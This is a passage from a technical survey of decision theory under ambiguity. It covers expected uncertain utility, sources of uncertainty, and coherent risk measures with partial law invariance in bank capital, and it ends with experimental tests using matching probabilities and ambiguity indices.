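In another of the paper's examples, the middle prizes matter. In the simplest case, with no aversion to risk or disappointment, the value of each set is the average of its members. The ticket act is then worth 0.2 × $30 + 0.5 × $35 + 0.3 × $43.33 = $36.50, and raising the $40 prize to $89 increases this to $41.40. Under the 2014 theory, raising that prize would not change the act's value.

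### What the extra generality costs

If middle prizes affect an act's value, the theory must give up the principle that an act is better if it pays more in every state. For example, suppose the state space is divided into four diffuse events, on which one act pays $0, $8, $9 and $10. A second act pays $0.01 on the first event and $10.01 on the other three. The second act pays more in every state, but a person who averages each act's distinct prizes values it at $5.01 and the first at $6.75.

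Grant, Roorda and Yang prove that this is unavoidable. If prizes are amounts of money and the principle holds, U can depend only on the best and worst members of a set, so the $40 prize again has no effect. They would rather drop the principle. In their view, a person knows only an act's envelope, and she cannot tell from the envelopes that the second act always pays more. That is a reasonable defence if she learns about acts from summaries of their possible payoffs. It is much weaker when she sees both acts laid out state by state, because she can then tell which one pays more without knowing any probabilities.

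A third example in the paper lets aversion to ambiguity depend on how good an act is. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) develops this idea for the Choquet model by replacing the single capacity with one for each level of value. Suppose someone with a sure utility of v is just willing to take a bet that gains her a if A occurs and loses her b if it doesn't. The capacity of A at that level is then b/(a + b). If she needs a gain of 0.15 to risk 0.10 when v is 0.3, but only a gain of 0.10 when v is 0.6, the capacity rises from 0.4 to 0.5. With a fixed capacity, adding the same sure utility in every state would have to raise an act's value by exactly that amount. Ozbek's model needs no sigma-algebra of known events, but it assumes expected utility for lotteries, so it does not explain Allais's choices.

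Grant, Rich and Stecher (2022), in *Bayes and Hurwicz without Bernoulli*, allow still more freedom in preferences under risk. The modeller specifies the events with known probabilities, and the person need only be probabilistically sophisticated about acts that depend on them. She converts any other act into an equivalent lottery, then values the lottery by a generalised certainty equivalent. The theory can accommodate someone who squares probabilities. Grant and colleagues also consider using Epstein and Zhang's test to find the known events, but their own theorem must then assume the structure of those events. *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility* derives that structure from axioms, but it requires betweenness.

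A two-stage model can also allow for both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices. In *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, Laeven and Stadje (2023) apply a weighting function to the known probabilities within each ambiguous state, and then take the worst case across probabilities for the states, with a penalty for implausible ones. Suppose someone squares known probabilities and thinks the drug from the earlier example has a 0.4 to 0.6 probability of success, with no penalty inside that range. She values a bet on heads at 0.25, the square of 0.5, and a bet on success at 0.4, the lowest probability in her range. She prefers the bet with unknown odds because the weighting applies only to the coin.

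### One person, several sources

That last person treats a coin and a drug trial differently, which is natural if a person's attitude to uncertainty depends on its kind. A *source* of uncertainty is a collection of events generated by the same mechanism, such as the weather in one city. In their 2009 slides, Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of a grid with four colours and four columns. Someone who assigns each colour and each column a probability of 1/4 may still value a $100 bet on yellow at $40 and a $100 bet on the first column at $35.

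Their paper *Hurwicz expected utility and subjective sources* (2015) builds this into a theory, using the case in which expected uncertain utility coincides with alpha-maxmin. The value of an act is

W(f) = α · min ∫ v(f) dπ + (1 − α) · max ∫ v(f) dπ,

where π runs over all the probability measures that agree with the prior μ on ideal events, and α equals 1 − t in the earlier notation.

*Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang, 2023) sets out this theory's definition of a source. A source is a probability measure π on a sigma-algebra of events such that, for everyone with the prior μ, whatever their α and v, a bet on A is at least as good as a bet on B exactly when π(A) ≥ π(B). Attitudes to ambiguity therefore never affect which event within a source is the better bet.

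A source can have this property without its events being ideal. Imagine three spinners, each equally likely to stop anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that events about all three are ideal. An organiser picks the spinner that counts, possibly after seeing where they stop, and the decision maker has no idea how. She can be sure that the chosen number is below 1/2 only if all three are, which has probability 1/8. More generally, an event that covers a fraction p of the scale has inner measure p³ and outer measure 1 − (1 − p)³. Both numbers rise with p, so everyone prefers to bet on the larger fraction, as though p were its probability. A bet on the event has the weight

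w(p) = α · p³ + (1 − α) · [1 − (1 − p)³].

The table gives the weights for a person with α = 0.6.

| p | One spinner (ideal) | Two spinners | Three spinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.882 | 0.837 |

With an even chance she would rather bet on the single spinner, but with a 10 percent chance she would rather bet on three. Experimenters also usually find that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

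Within each source, she values acts with more than two prizes by *rank-dependent utility*, which is Choquet's formula with w(p) as the capacity. If $1 million again has utility 0.87 and three spinners determine Allais's prizes, she values A at 0.870, B at 0.869, C at 0.103 and D at 0.109. So she makes Allais's choices, A over B and D over C, though she would maximise expected utility if one spinner determined the prizes.

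Gul and Pesendorfer prove that every source corresponds to a power series,

γ(p) = a₁p + a₂p² + a₃p³ + …,

with no negative coefficients and a sum of 1, where γ(p) is the inner measure of an event with source probability p. One can think of aₙ as the probability that the organiser has n spinners to choose from. A source is more uncertain than another if its γ is never higher. Some pairs have no ranking. Two spinners have a lower γ than an even chance of one or four when p is 0.5 (0.25 against 0.28), but a higher one when p is 0.9 (0.81 against 0.78).

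To make the theory measurable, Bleichrodt and colleagues replace the infinite list of coefficients with one number β, unrelated to the β for disappointment. Their formula is

γ(p) = (1 − β)p / [(1 + β)(1 − p) + (1 − β)p].

The source is ideal when β = 0, and a higher β means the person perceives more ambiguity. When β is 1/2, the coefficients are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, each two-thirds of the one before.

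### Can one attitude cover every source?

The theory strongly restricts how sources can differ, because only γ changes from source to source, while α and v stay the same. If α is above 1/2, then w(p) + w(1 − p) can never exceed 1, so no source can make both sides of an even bet more attractive than an ideal coin. Yet some basketball fans dislike ambiguity in Ellsberg's urns but welcome it when betting on games. The theory can describe them only if the announced odds they turn down do not come from an ideal source.

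Bleichrodt and colleagues accept that possibility. Ideal events are the ones a person finds least uncertain, and these need not be events with announced probabilities. This makes the theory compatible with Allais's choices, but an experimenter can no longer assume that bets on an urn with known contents show how someone treats her ideal events.

Chew and Sagi (2004), in *Event Exchangeability*, do not use a privileged source. They call two disjoint events *exchangeable* if the person is always indifferent to swapping the prizes on them, and *comparable* if one contains a part that is exchangeable with the other. A *small world* is a collection of mutually comparable events, as large as certain consistency conditions allow. Each small world has its own probability measure.

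In their example, an urn holds 50 red balls numbered 1 to 50 and 50 balls numbered 51 to 100 that are each green or blue. Green and blue are exchangeable. Suppose green is also exchangeable with the red balls numbered 1 to n, where n is at most 25. Blue is then exchangeable with the next n red balls, so green-or-blue is exchangeable with the first 2n. But green-or-blue is also exchangeable with all 50 red balls, because there are 50 of each. The red balls after 2n therefore cannot matter to the decision maker, so n must be 25 and green must have probability 1/4.

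Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices regards no set of red balls as exchangeable with the green balls. Green and blue therefore belong to one small world and red to another. Chew and Sagi derive this from weak conditions. For instance, they don't assume that a better prize on an event always improves an act. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either child for certain. But their conditions do not connect a person's attitude in one small world to her attitude in another.

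*Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2025) provides tools for comparing attitudes toward different sources of uncertainty. Usually the analyst specifies the sources. A source is *uniform* if a person ranks the acts that depend on it by their outcome distributions under a probability measure P for that source. She then gives an event A the weight w(P(A)), where the weighting function w is also specific to the source. This function may be curved even for the source with known probabilities, so the theory allows Allais's choices without special treatment. Ellsberg's choices come from a difference between the weighting functions of two sources.

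People can treat sources of uncertainty differently in two respects. The first is *source preference*, a preference for betting on one source over another. Suppose someone finds a bet on red from an urn with unknown proportions of red and black balls as good as a bet on red from an urn with 45 percent red and 55 percent black balls. If she treats the two colours in the unknown urn alike, she also values a bet on black from it as a 45 percent chance, so she prefers to bet on black from the known urn. The second is *insensitivity*, a reduced ability to tell middling likelihoods apart. To an insensitive person, chances of 30 percent and 60 percent may feel much the same when they concern a foreign stock index, and she may therefore undervalue a measure that reduces a risk without eliminating it.

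A person can be insensitive without disliking ambiguity. With α = 1/2 and three spinners, an event with probability 0.1 has weight 0.136 and its complement has weight 0.864. The weights add up to 1, so she is neutral by the usual test, even though ambiguity affects her choices. Baillon and colleagues distinguish this indifference from true neutrality, in which she treats the source exactly as she treats known probabilities.

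They also object that Gul and Pesendorfer's approach is impractical, because an observer has to find all the ideal events before calculating an inner measure. They find diffuse events unrealistic, for reasons like those in the earlier example of betting on "v is below 0.01" and "v is below 0.99". Source theory avoids both problems when an act depends on one source. It is less useful when an act depends on two, because the weights within each source do not determine the weight of an event that combines them.

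### Which source comes first?

Combined acts are where the trouble with monotonicity starts. Suppose a fair coin and the drug trial together decide a payoff in units of utility:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 |

Someone values bets on heads and on tails at 0.5 each, and bets on success and on failure at 0.4 each. She can choose either this act or a sure 0.45.

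If she thinks about the trial first, the act gives her a bet on heads after success and a bet on tails after failure. Each is worth 0.5, so she should take the act. If she thinks about the coin first, the act gives her a bet on success after heads and a bet on failure after tails. Each is worth only 0.4, so she should take the sure payment. Both arguments use the reasonable principle that an act is better if it is better for every outcome of one source. She cannot follow this principle for both sources without giving up her different attitudes to them.

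Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026) call this the monotonicity problem in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, and trace many current debates in behavioural decision theory to it. In a 2024 version, they include the dispute over whether fairness requires equal chances or equal results. The question in the title is whether to combine the rows or the columns of such a table first.

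Models built on Anscombe and Aumann's two-stage acts put the ambiguous source first, as does Laeven and Stadje's model. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) argue that this makes sense if the ambiguous source resolves before the coin, but is too restrictive as a general rule. They dispute the usual conclusion that a person sees an act like the one in the table as free of ambiguity. In *Sources of Uncertainty and Subjective Prices*, Cappelli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2019) find a certainty equivalent for each source, convert these into a common unit and then combine them. This method suits an investor whose holdings divide into one part per source, but the act in the table does not divide that way.

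Expected uncertain utility puts the ideal events first. If the coin is ideal and success is diffuse, the envelope of the act in the table is [0, 1] whether the coin lands heads or tails. The act's value is therefore t, the same as that of a bet on success alone, so she gains nothing by tossing the coin.

This bears on Raiffa's objection to Ellsberg. Under the theory, an ideal coin toss between the bets on black and on red or yellow is worth 1/6 + 2t/3, which is only 1/3 when t is 1/4. A coin toss between the other two bets, on red and on black or yellow, is worth 1/2. Someone who follows the theory therefore has the preference between the two coin tosses that Raiffa presumed, even though both win with probability one half whichever ball comes out. She avoids inconsistency only by refusing to reason ball by ball. If she could toss the coin after the draw, with the ball still hidden, it would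 be hard to explain to her why that reasoning is wrong.

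## How are model-certain events used in measuring financial risk?

A bank or insurer must decide how much capital to hold against possible losses, and it usually trusts its statistical model more for some losses, such as ordinary property claims, than for others, such as losses on a stock with a short history. Shen and colleagues start with a reference probability P that covers every event. The firm then chooses a sigma-algebra G of model-certain events, for which it considers P accurate.

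### Measuring risk in dollars

A *risk measure* ρ gives each financial position a number, usually the capital that a firm should hold to make the position acceptable. The position is described by its loss X, and a negative loss is a profit. Suppose a portfolio of property claims loses $100 million with probability 1 percent and nothing otherwise. Bank regulation uses two measures that treat this portfolio very differently:

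- *Value-at-Risk* at the 97.5 percent level is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with a probability of at least 97.5 percent. Here it is zero.
- *Expected Shortfall* at the same level is the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. The loss of $100 million occurs in 1 of those 2.5 percentage points, so the Expected Shortfall is $40 million.

Expected Shortfall is the standard measure of market risk in the international banking rules of 2019. It is also *coherent*, a term that Philippe Artzner and three colleagues introduced in 1999 for risk measures with four properties:

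- Adding a certain loss of $1 adds $1 to the capital.
- If one position loses at least as much as another in every state, it needs at least as much capital.
- Doubling a position doubles its capital, and the same goes for any other multiple.
- A mixture of two positions needs no more capital than the same mixture of their separate amounts.

Value-at-Risk lacks the last property. Suppose two independent positions each lose $100 million with probability 2 percent. Each has a Value-at-Risk of zero, but a position holding half of each loses at least $50 million with a probability of almost 4 percent, so its Value-at-Risk is $50 million.

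Given a mild continuity condition, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected loss over some set C of probability measures:

ρ(X) = sup { E_p[X] : p ∈ C }.

For Expected Shortfall at the 97.5 percent level, C contains every probability measure under which no event is more than 40 times as likely as under P. The 1 percent chance of losing $100 million can therefore become a 40 percent chance, which again gives an expected loss of $40 million. If utility is the negative of the loss, this is the maxmin formula and C is the decision maker's set of priors. These priors can reflect a dislike of large losses as well as doubts about the model, so nobody has to believe that the chance is 40 percent.

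### Equal distributions, unequal risks

Expected Shortfall is law invariant, so two positions with the same distribution under P need the same capital. This allows a firm to calculate capital from an estimated distribution. According to *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026), law invariance is one of the four axioms that Ruodu Wang and Ričardas Zitikis used to characterise Expected Shortfall.

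Suppose the firm's model also gives the stock a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million. Law invariance then requires $40 million of capital for the stock, the same as for the claims. But the firm has so little data that it cannot rule out a 2 percent chance, which would call for $80 million. Shen and colleagues point to the 2008 financial crisis, when questionable models of mortgage defaults understated the losses on mortgage-backed securities and left many companies with too little capital.

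Their alternative, *partial law invariance*, requires

ρ(X) = ρ(Y) whenever X and Y have the same distribution under P and both depend only on events in G.

Two portfolios of property claims with the same distribution must still get the same capital, but the stock can get more. If G contains every event, the condition becomes full law invariance. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) weakens law invariance differently, by letting capital depend on both the loss's final distribution and when information about the loss arrives.

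Partial law invariance does not require caution about the stock, so a firm that wants extra capital for it has to choose a measure that requires it. For example, the *entropic* risk measure, log E[e^X], gives a 50 percent chance of losing 1 a value of 0.62, compared with the average loss of 0.50. Shen and colleagues describe two ways to adapt it. The first replaces each position by its expected loss given the events in G and then applies the measure, which gives 0.62 for a bet on the claims and 0.50 for the same bet on something independent of them. The second applies the measure separately within each scenario for the claims and averages the results, which gives 0.50 for the bet on the claims and 0.62 for the independent bet. Both versions are partially law invariant, although the first penalises only the risks that the firm understands.

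### A condition on the priors

Shen and colleagues' main theorem describes the coherent risk measures that are partially law invariant, again with the continuity condition. The priors in C, restricted to events in G, must form a law-invariant set. This means that if the set contains one way of reweighting the events in G, it also contains every rearrangement of those weights among events that are equally likely under P. The exact condition applies to the set together with its limits. Shen and colleagues leave open whether the limits are needed, and found no example in which including them makes a difference.

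For example, suppose claims are equally likely to be heavy or light, and the stock is equally likely to rise or fall. Let C consist of two priors and their mixtures. Under both priors, the stock falls with probability 0.7, independently of the claims. The probability of heavy claims is 0.6 under one prior and 0.4 under the other.

| Position | Probability of loss under P | Capital |
|---|---|---|
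| Lose $100 if claims are heavy | 1/2 | $60 |
| Lose $100 if claims are light | 1/2 | $60 |
| Lose $100 if the stock falls | 1/2 | $70 |
| Lose $100 if the stock rises | 1/2 | $30 |

The restricted priors treat heavy and light claims alike, so the measure is partially law invariant. If the theorem also required this of the whole priors, C would need to include a prior that assigns probability 0.7 to a rise in the stock. The firm could then no longer worry more about a fall than about a rise.

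The priors can disagree about the claims. In this example, the probability of heavy claims ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. If the priors agreed with P on every event in G, the firm would value positions that depend only on the claims at their expected loss. Under full law invariance, that agreement would leave only one prior in C, by Marinacci's theorem. Partial law invariance imposes symmetry only on G, so the priors can still disagree about the stock.

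A second theorem separates the two parts of such a measure:

ρ(X) = sup { E_μ[X] + τ_μ(X) : μ ∈ R }.

Here R is a set of probability measures on G. The firm calculates E_μ[X] using μ for the events in G and P for the conditional probabilities of everything else. The adjustment τ_μ allows for doubts about those conditional probabilities. It is zero for any position that depends only on G and can be positive or negative for other positions.

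Shen and colleagues also define *strong partial law invariance*. Suppose X and Y depend only on G and have the same distribution, and Z is a position whose expected loss under P is zero whatever happens in G. The stronger condition requires X + Z and Y + Z to get the same capital. One of their examples shows how this can fail. Let a and b be independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the firm trusts its model only for a. The three positions are X = a, Y = 1 − a and Z = b − 1/2. The risk measure takes the larger of two values:

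- the Expected Shortfall, at the 50 percent level, of the expected loss given a;
- the expected loss under a prior that makes high values of both a and b more likely.

X and Y each have a value of 3/4. Adding Z raises the value for X to 5/6 but leaves the value for Y at 3/4, because the prior that is bad for Z is also bad for X but good for Y.

The stronger condition is mathematically convenient. Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that every law-invariant coherent risk measure is a worst case over weighted averages of Expected Shortfalls at different levels. A similar formula holds under strong partial law invariance, with Expected Shortfall applied to the expected loss given G and an adjustment for the rest. But a firm may have good reason to reject the condition. If a measures the severity of hurricanes and b the losses on a local bank's stock, it makes sense to hold more capital against Z combined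 with a position that loses money in hurricanes than against Z combined with one that gains.

### When do competing models agree about a source?

A firm can start with a set Q of models it takes seriously instead of choosing C directly. Dividing an event's probability under one of these models by its probability under P gives a likelihood factor, which the firm can calculate for each state. Shen and colleagues prove that if the events in G are independent of all these factors, every model in Q assigns those events the same probabilities as P does. Any risk measure that depends only on a position's distribution under each model in Q is then partially law invariant.

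Suppose a model raises the probability of a fall in the stock from 0.5 to 0.7. The factor is then 1.4 in states where the stock falls and 0.6 in states where it rises, whether claims are heavy or light. If claims and the stock are independent under P, the probability of heavy claims therefore stays at 0.5.

A model agrees with P about G exactly when the factor averages 1 within every scenario for G, so the factor need not be independent of G. For example, a model could change the odds of a fall in the stock only when claims are heavy. The factor would then depend on the claims, but the probabilities of the claims would not change.

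The maxmin, smooth and variational models of choice can all be made partially law invariant by adding a lottery device. The device draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and every model that the decision maker considers treats this number as uniform and independent of everything else. If a position depends only on the number, it has the same expected utility k under every model:

- Maxmin takes the lowest expected utility, which is k.
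- The smooth model gives φ(k), as it does for any unambiguous act, and this ranks the positions in the same order as k.
- Variational preferences add a penalty to each expected utility and take the lowest total. At least one model has a penalty of zero, so the result is k.

In each case, two positions with the same distribution get the same value because the modeller assumes that nobody doubts the device. This assumption doesn't help a firm decide whether to be as confident in its data on property claims.

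### Worst-case Expected Shortfall

Once the firm has a set Q of models that agree with P on G, it can calculate the Expected Shortfall of a position under each model and hold enough capital to cover the largest result. For the property claims, the Expected Shortfall is $40 million under every model. For the stock, if the probability of the loss could be as high as 2 percent, the largest Expected Shortfall is $80 million.

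The set C behind this risk measure is larger than Q. It contains every probability measure that makes no event more than 40 times as likely as it is under some model in Q. The priors in C therefore assign different probabilities to the claims even though the models in Q don't, which is why the main theorem requires symmetry on G instead of agreement.

Shen and colleagues use a parameter β, between 0 and 1, to describe how much the firm doubts P outside G. Q then contains every model that matches P on G and gives no event more than 1/(1 − β) times its probability under P. When β = 0, Q contains only P. When β = 1/2, a model can at most double the probability of an event, as in the stock example. For a position independent of G, using Q instead of P has the same effect as raising the level of Expected Shortfall from α to 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β). With β = 1/2, the 95 percent level becomes 97.5 percent.

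It would be impractical to calculate Expected Shortfall under every model in Q, but there is a shortcut. Write (X − x)⁺ for the amount by which the loss exceeds x, or zero if it does not. Then

ρ(X) = min over x of { x + E[ ES_β((X − x)⁺ | G) ] / (1 − α) },

where ES_β(· | G) is the Expected Shortfall at level β within each scenario for G. The derivation has three steps:

1. Under a single model, Expected Shortfall is the minimum over x of x plus the expected excess divided by 1 − α.
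2. A minimax theorem lets the firm find the worst model for each x first, and then choose x.
3. All the models give the scenarios in G the same probabilities. The firm can therefore find the worst expected excess within each scenario and average the results using P.

For the stock, the minimum is at x = 0. The worst expected excess is $2 million, and dividing by 0.025 gives $80 million.

The third step works only if Q contains certain combinations of its models. If one model in Q is the worst when claims are heavy and another is the worst when they are light, Q must also contain the model that follows the first in heavy years and the second in light ones. A short list of models from different experts would usually fail this condition. So would the set of all models within a fixed total divergence from P, because one model can diverge mainly in heavy years and another mainly in light years,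 and the combined model, which diverges in both, can exceed the limit.

### An investment example

Shen and colleagues apply the formula to an investor who divides her money between two positions. The losses on each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and their correlation is 0.5. She trusts the model only for the first position, and wants to minimize her worst-case Expected Shortfall at the 95 percent level. If she puts everything in the first position, her Expected Shortfall is 20.6 percent of her money, however much she doubts the rest of the model. If she has no doubts and neither position has an expected gain, she can reduce this to 17.9 percent by splitting her money equally.

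As β rises, she shifts her money steadily towards the first position. The first position has no expected gain, and Shen and colleagues plot the shift for three values of the expected gain on the second. Their formula implies the figures below. She puts all her money in the first position once a model can make an event sufficiently more likely than it is under P, and the last column shows how many times more likely that is.

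| Expected gain on second position | Share in first position with no doubts | Factor at which she holds only the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 28% | 10 |
| 10% | 2% | 41 |

These factors correspond to β values of about 0.71, 0.90 and 0.98. A higher expected gain compensates her for only a limited amount of doubt.

Shen and colleagues also fix β at 0.95, which allows a factor of 20, and vary the standard deviation of the second position. If it is very small, the investor puts everything in the second position despite her doubts, because that position looks safer than the first even under the worst model. But if neither position has an expected gain, she holds only the first once the second's estimated standard deviation exceeds about 7.3 percent, even though the first's is 10 percent.

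The choice of β therefore matters a great deal. In the first row of the table, the investor raises her holding in the first position from half her money to all of it as β rises from 1 to 3.5. The theory includes no rule for choosing β, so she would need some evidence about how wrong models of this kind have been in the past.

### Known losses with an unknown total

A firm may trust its model for each of several losses but not for how they occur together. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) calls this dependence extremely difficult to model statistically, especially with many losses. The problem is the same as in the four-colour urn, where two events have known probabilities but their intersection does not.

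Suppose two positions each lose $100 million with probability 2 percent. At the 97.5 percent level, each has a Value-at-Risk of zero and an Expected Shortfall of $80 million. For the total, the figures depend on how the losses are related:

| The two losses occur | Value-at-Risk of the total | Expected Shortfall of the total |
|---|---|---|
| always together | $0 | $160 million |
| independently | $100 million | $101.6 million |
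| never together | $100 million | $100 million |

Expected Shortfall is highest when the losses always occur together, and this worst case is the sum of the two losses' separate Expected Shortfalls. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) derives this kind of result for losses with identical distributions. The worst case for Value-at-Risk is harder to find, because in this example Value-at-Risk is higher when the losses occur separately. According to *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020), this worst case generally has no analytical formula, and *The upper copula capacity* (2026) still describes finding it as a difficult question.

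*Upper Comonotonicity* considers 1,000 borrowers who each have a 1 percent probability of default, with correlations below 0.1. At the 99.9 percent level, the worst-case Value-at-Risk is 50 times the Value-at-Risk that applies if a once-in-a-thousand-years event has not yet been observed.

Shen and colleagues treat each loss as its own source and consider three requirements, from weakest to strongest:

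- Two positions that depend on the same source get the same capital if they have the same distribution under P.
- This also applies to two positions that depend on different sources.
- It also applies to positions that combine sources, such as the total of two losses.

The third is too strong here because the firm does not know the distribution of the total. Shen and colleagues give an example that meets the first two. The losses are normally distributed with known means and variances, but their correlations could be anywhere from zero to their estimated values, and the firm uses the worst Expected Shortfall in this range. Suppose two losses each have a standard deviation of $10 million, and their estimated correlation is 0.5. If the firm bears the sum of the losses, the worst correlation is 0.5, and the firm holds about $35.7 million in capital at the 95 percent level. If one position hedges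 the other, so that the firm bears the difference between the losses, the worst correlation is zero and the capital is about $29.2 million.

The first requirement allows a firm to doubt some sources more than others. For example, it could use the entropic measure (1/θ) log E[e^(θX)], with a higher θ for sources whose models it trusts less. A 50 percent chance of losing 1 then gets a value of 0.50 when θ is close to 0, 0.62 when θ is 1, and 0.72 when θ is 2. This form comes from work by Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which the decision maker considers every alternative model but subtracts a penalty for its distance from P. The measure is law invariant on each source, even those whose models the firm doubts. A firm should want law invariance on a model-certain source, but an observer who finds law invariance on a source therefore cannot conclude that the firm trusts its model there.

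All the sources share the reference probability P, whereas source theory allows a different subjective probability for each. A coherent risk measure is also monotonic across sources, and Shen and colleagues note that this property is difficult to build into source theory.

### Does the firm need a probability for every event?

The definition of partial law invariance uses P only on G. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, adopt the same condition, which they call "risk conformity", and start with a probability on G alone. They extend this to other events with a capacity ν that equals P on G. An act's value is the Choquet integral of its utility with the weights g(ν(A)), where g describes how the person distorts known probabilities. The person can therefore make Allais's choices. Van Oosten and Wang add a probability for all events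 only later, to define one form of ambiguity aversion.

Worst-case Expected Shortfall evaluates a position under each model and then combines the results. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, describe an alternative in which the decision maker settles on a single distribution for each act and evaluates that. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, which has blue balls instead of black ones, she gives the bet on blue a winning probability of 0.25 and the bet on yellow 0.28, which add up to less than the known 2/3 probability of drawing blue or yellow. If the prizes are $4 on red, $5 on yellow and $6 on blue, the bets are worth $1.33, $1.40 and $1.50 to a risk-neutral decision maker. If her utility is the square root of the prize, the order reverses. She can rank the bets in both cases without considering all 61 possible urns.

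In expected uncertain utility, a person's choices reveal which events have probabilities, while Shen and colleagues' firm chooses G using its data and judgement. Partial law invariance is also less restrictive on the events in G, since a firm can use Expected Shortfall for the claims even though it is not an expected utility.

The two approaches differ more on events outside G. Suppose the stock's 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss is independent of the property claims, and only events about the claims are ideal. In expected uncertain utility, the loss is then a diffuse event, and the decision maker treats it exactly like an event that the firm's model gives probability 99 percent. If she considers only the worst outcome, she treats the $100 million loss as certain. With a reference probability, the firm can express intermediate levels of doubt. Its worst-case expected loss is $1 million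 with β = 0 and $2 million with β = 1/2, and it reaches $100 million only when β is 0.99.

This precision depends on numbers the firm does not fully trust. It also requires every competing model to assign probability zero to any event that has probability zero under P. If the firm's model assumes that a currency will keep its fixed exchange rate, raising β will never add capital to cover a change in that rate.

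## Do people choose as these theories say?

If a subject prefers one bet to another that she ought to find equally good, a defender of expected uncertain utility can reply that she had a hunch about one of the events. Most experiments therefore test the theory together with an assumption about what the subjects know. Four of its claims are open to this kind of test:

- People maximise expected utility when they know the probabilities.
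- They are indifferent between bets on any two diffuse events.
- If they know only that the outcome belongs to some set, they care only about the best and worst members of the set.
- An event that is ideal in one choice is ideal in every other.

Allais's choices contradict the first claim if events with announced probabilities are ideal. Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017), in *Using methods from machine learning to evaluate behavioral models of choice*, found more evidence against it. They collected about 6,000 choices from over 600 people and compared economic models with machine-learning models, using the accuracy of the latter to measure how predictable the choices were. When subjects knew the probabilities, a version of expected utility with weighted probabilities predicted new choices as well as machine learning did. This counts against the claim because someone who weights probabilities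 violates the sure-thing principle.

Peysakhovich and Naecker found that when subjects did not know the probabilities, a linear version of maxmin and a second-order expected utility model both predicted choices less accurately than machine learning. They did not test expected uncertain utility, although it also gives a linear formula for bets with two fixed prizes. Behavioural theory can also improve machine learning. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues added insights from a behavioural model to a learning algorithm, which then outperformed deep learning on large datasets.

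### Matching probabilities

The *matching probability* of an event A, written m(A), is the known probability at which a person is indifferent between a bet that pays a prize if A occurs and a bet that pays the same prize with that probability. Because both bets pay the same prize, the experimenter does not need to know how much the person values money or whether she maximises expected utility.

A single matching probability is hard to interpret. If someone gives "the stock index will fall" a matching probability of 0.2, she may dislike the ambiguity, or she may just not expect a fall. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, solved this problem by asking about three events that cover all the possibilities, and about their complements. Suppose a person gives these answers about tomorrow's index:

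| Event | Matching probability | Complement | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises | 0.30 | It falls or barely moves | 0.50 |
| It barely moves | 0.40 | It rises or falls | 0.40 |
| It falls | 0.20 | It rises or barely moves | 0.60 |

The average for the single events is mₛ = 0.30, and the average for their complements is m꜀ = 0.50. If she treated her beliefs like known probabilities, the averages would be 1/3 and 2/3, whatever she thought of the market, because the probabilities of the three events add up to 1. Two indices measure how far she departs from this:

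- Ambiguity aversion is b = 1 − m꜀ − mₛ = 0.20. On average, the matching probabilities of an event and its complement fall short of 1 by this much.
- Insensitivity is a = 1 − 3(m꜀ − mₛ) = 0.40. Her averages differ by 0.20 instead of 1/3, so 40 percent of the normal difference is missing.

Expected uncertain utility can explain all six answers. Suppose her prior gives 0.2 to a rise, 0.3 to little movement and 0.1 to a fall, and she cannot assign the remaining 0.4 to any one of the three. If t, the utility of an unresolved bet, is 0.25, each matching probability is the probability she can assign to the event plus 0.25 × 0.4. For example, the matching probability of a rise is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Here a is the unassigned probability and b is a(1 − 2t), so the two indices separate her perception of ambiguity from her attitude to it.

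### Do the indices work for all events and all models?

*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalised this method. A *belief hedge* is a collection of events in which each state belongs to exactly half of the events, and the total size of the events containing a state is the same for every state. An event's size is the number of basic events it includes. Unknown beliefs then cancel out, much as a financial hedge cancels out unknown prices. Baillon and colleagues prove that both indices are zero for every ambiguity-neutral person if and only if the events form a belief hedge.

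Baillon and colleagues give the example of an imaginary player in a game where the opponent chooses one of six effort levels. Her matching probabilities average 0.267 for the single levels and 0.65 for their complements, which gives b = 0.08. An ambiguity-neutral player's averages would be 1/6 and 5/6, a difference of 0.667. Hers differ by only 0.383, so a = 0.43. They interpret this as underestimating the marginal benefit of a precaution by a factor of almost 2.

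The measure for "all events and all models" in the subtitle of *Belief hedges* has two limitations. First, in the smooth model and in Gul and Pesendorfer's 2014 theory, the indices can change with the prizes, so a researcher has to measure them again for each pair of prizes. Second, the formal results assume that improving the prize on any event that matters makes an act strictly better. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, three diffuse events that divide up the state space violate this assumption. The formulas still give b = 1 − 2t and a = 1 for these events, because every matching probability equals t.

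The insensitivity index, a, can also be zero when there is ambiguity. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, expected uncertain utility values bets on the three colours and their complements so that m꜀ − mₛ is exactly 1/3. This makes a zero even if the person knows nothing about how the 60 black and yellow balls divide. Baillon and colleagues use the same kind of urn to show that the indices depend on which events one asks about. If the balls are also numbered, the indices suggest complete neutrality when the non-red balls are divided into odd and even instead of black and yellow. Baillon and colleagues regard the indices as averages when ambiguity is spread unevenly over the events, as it is in this urn.

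### Is the attitude constant when the prizes are fixed?

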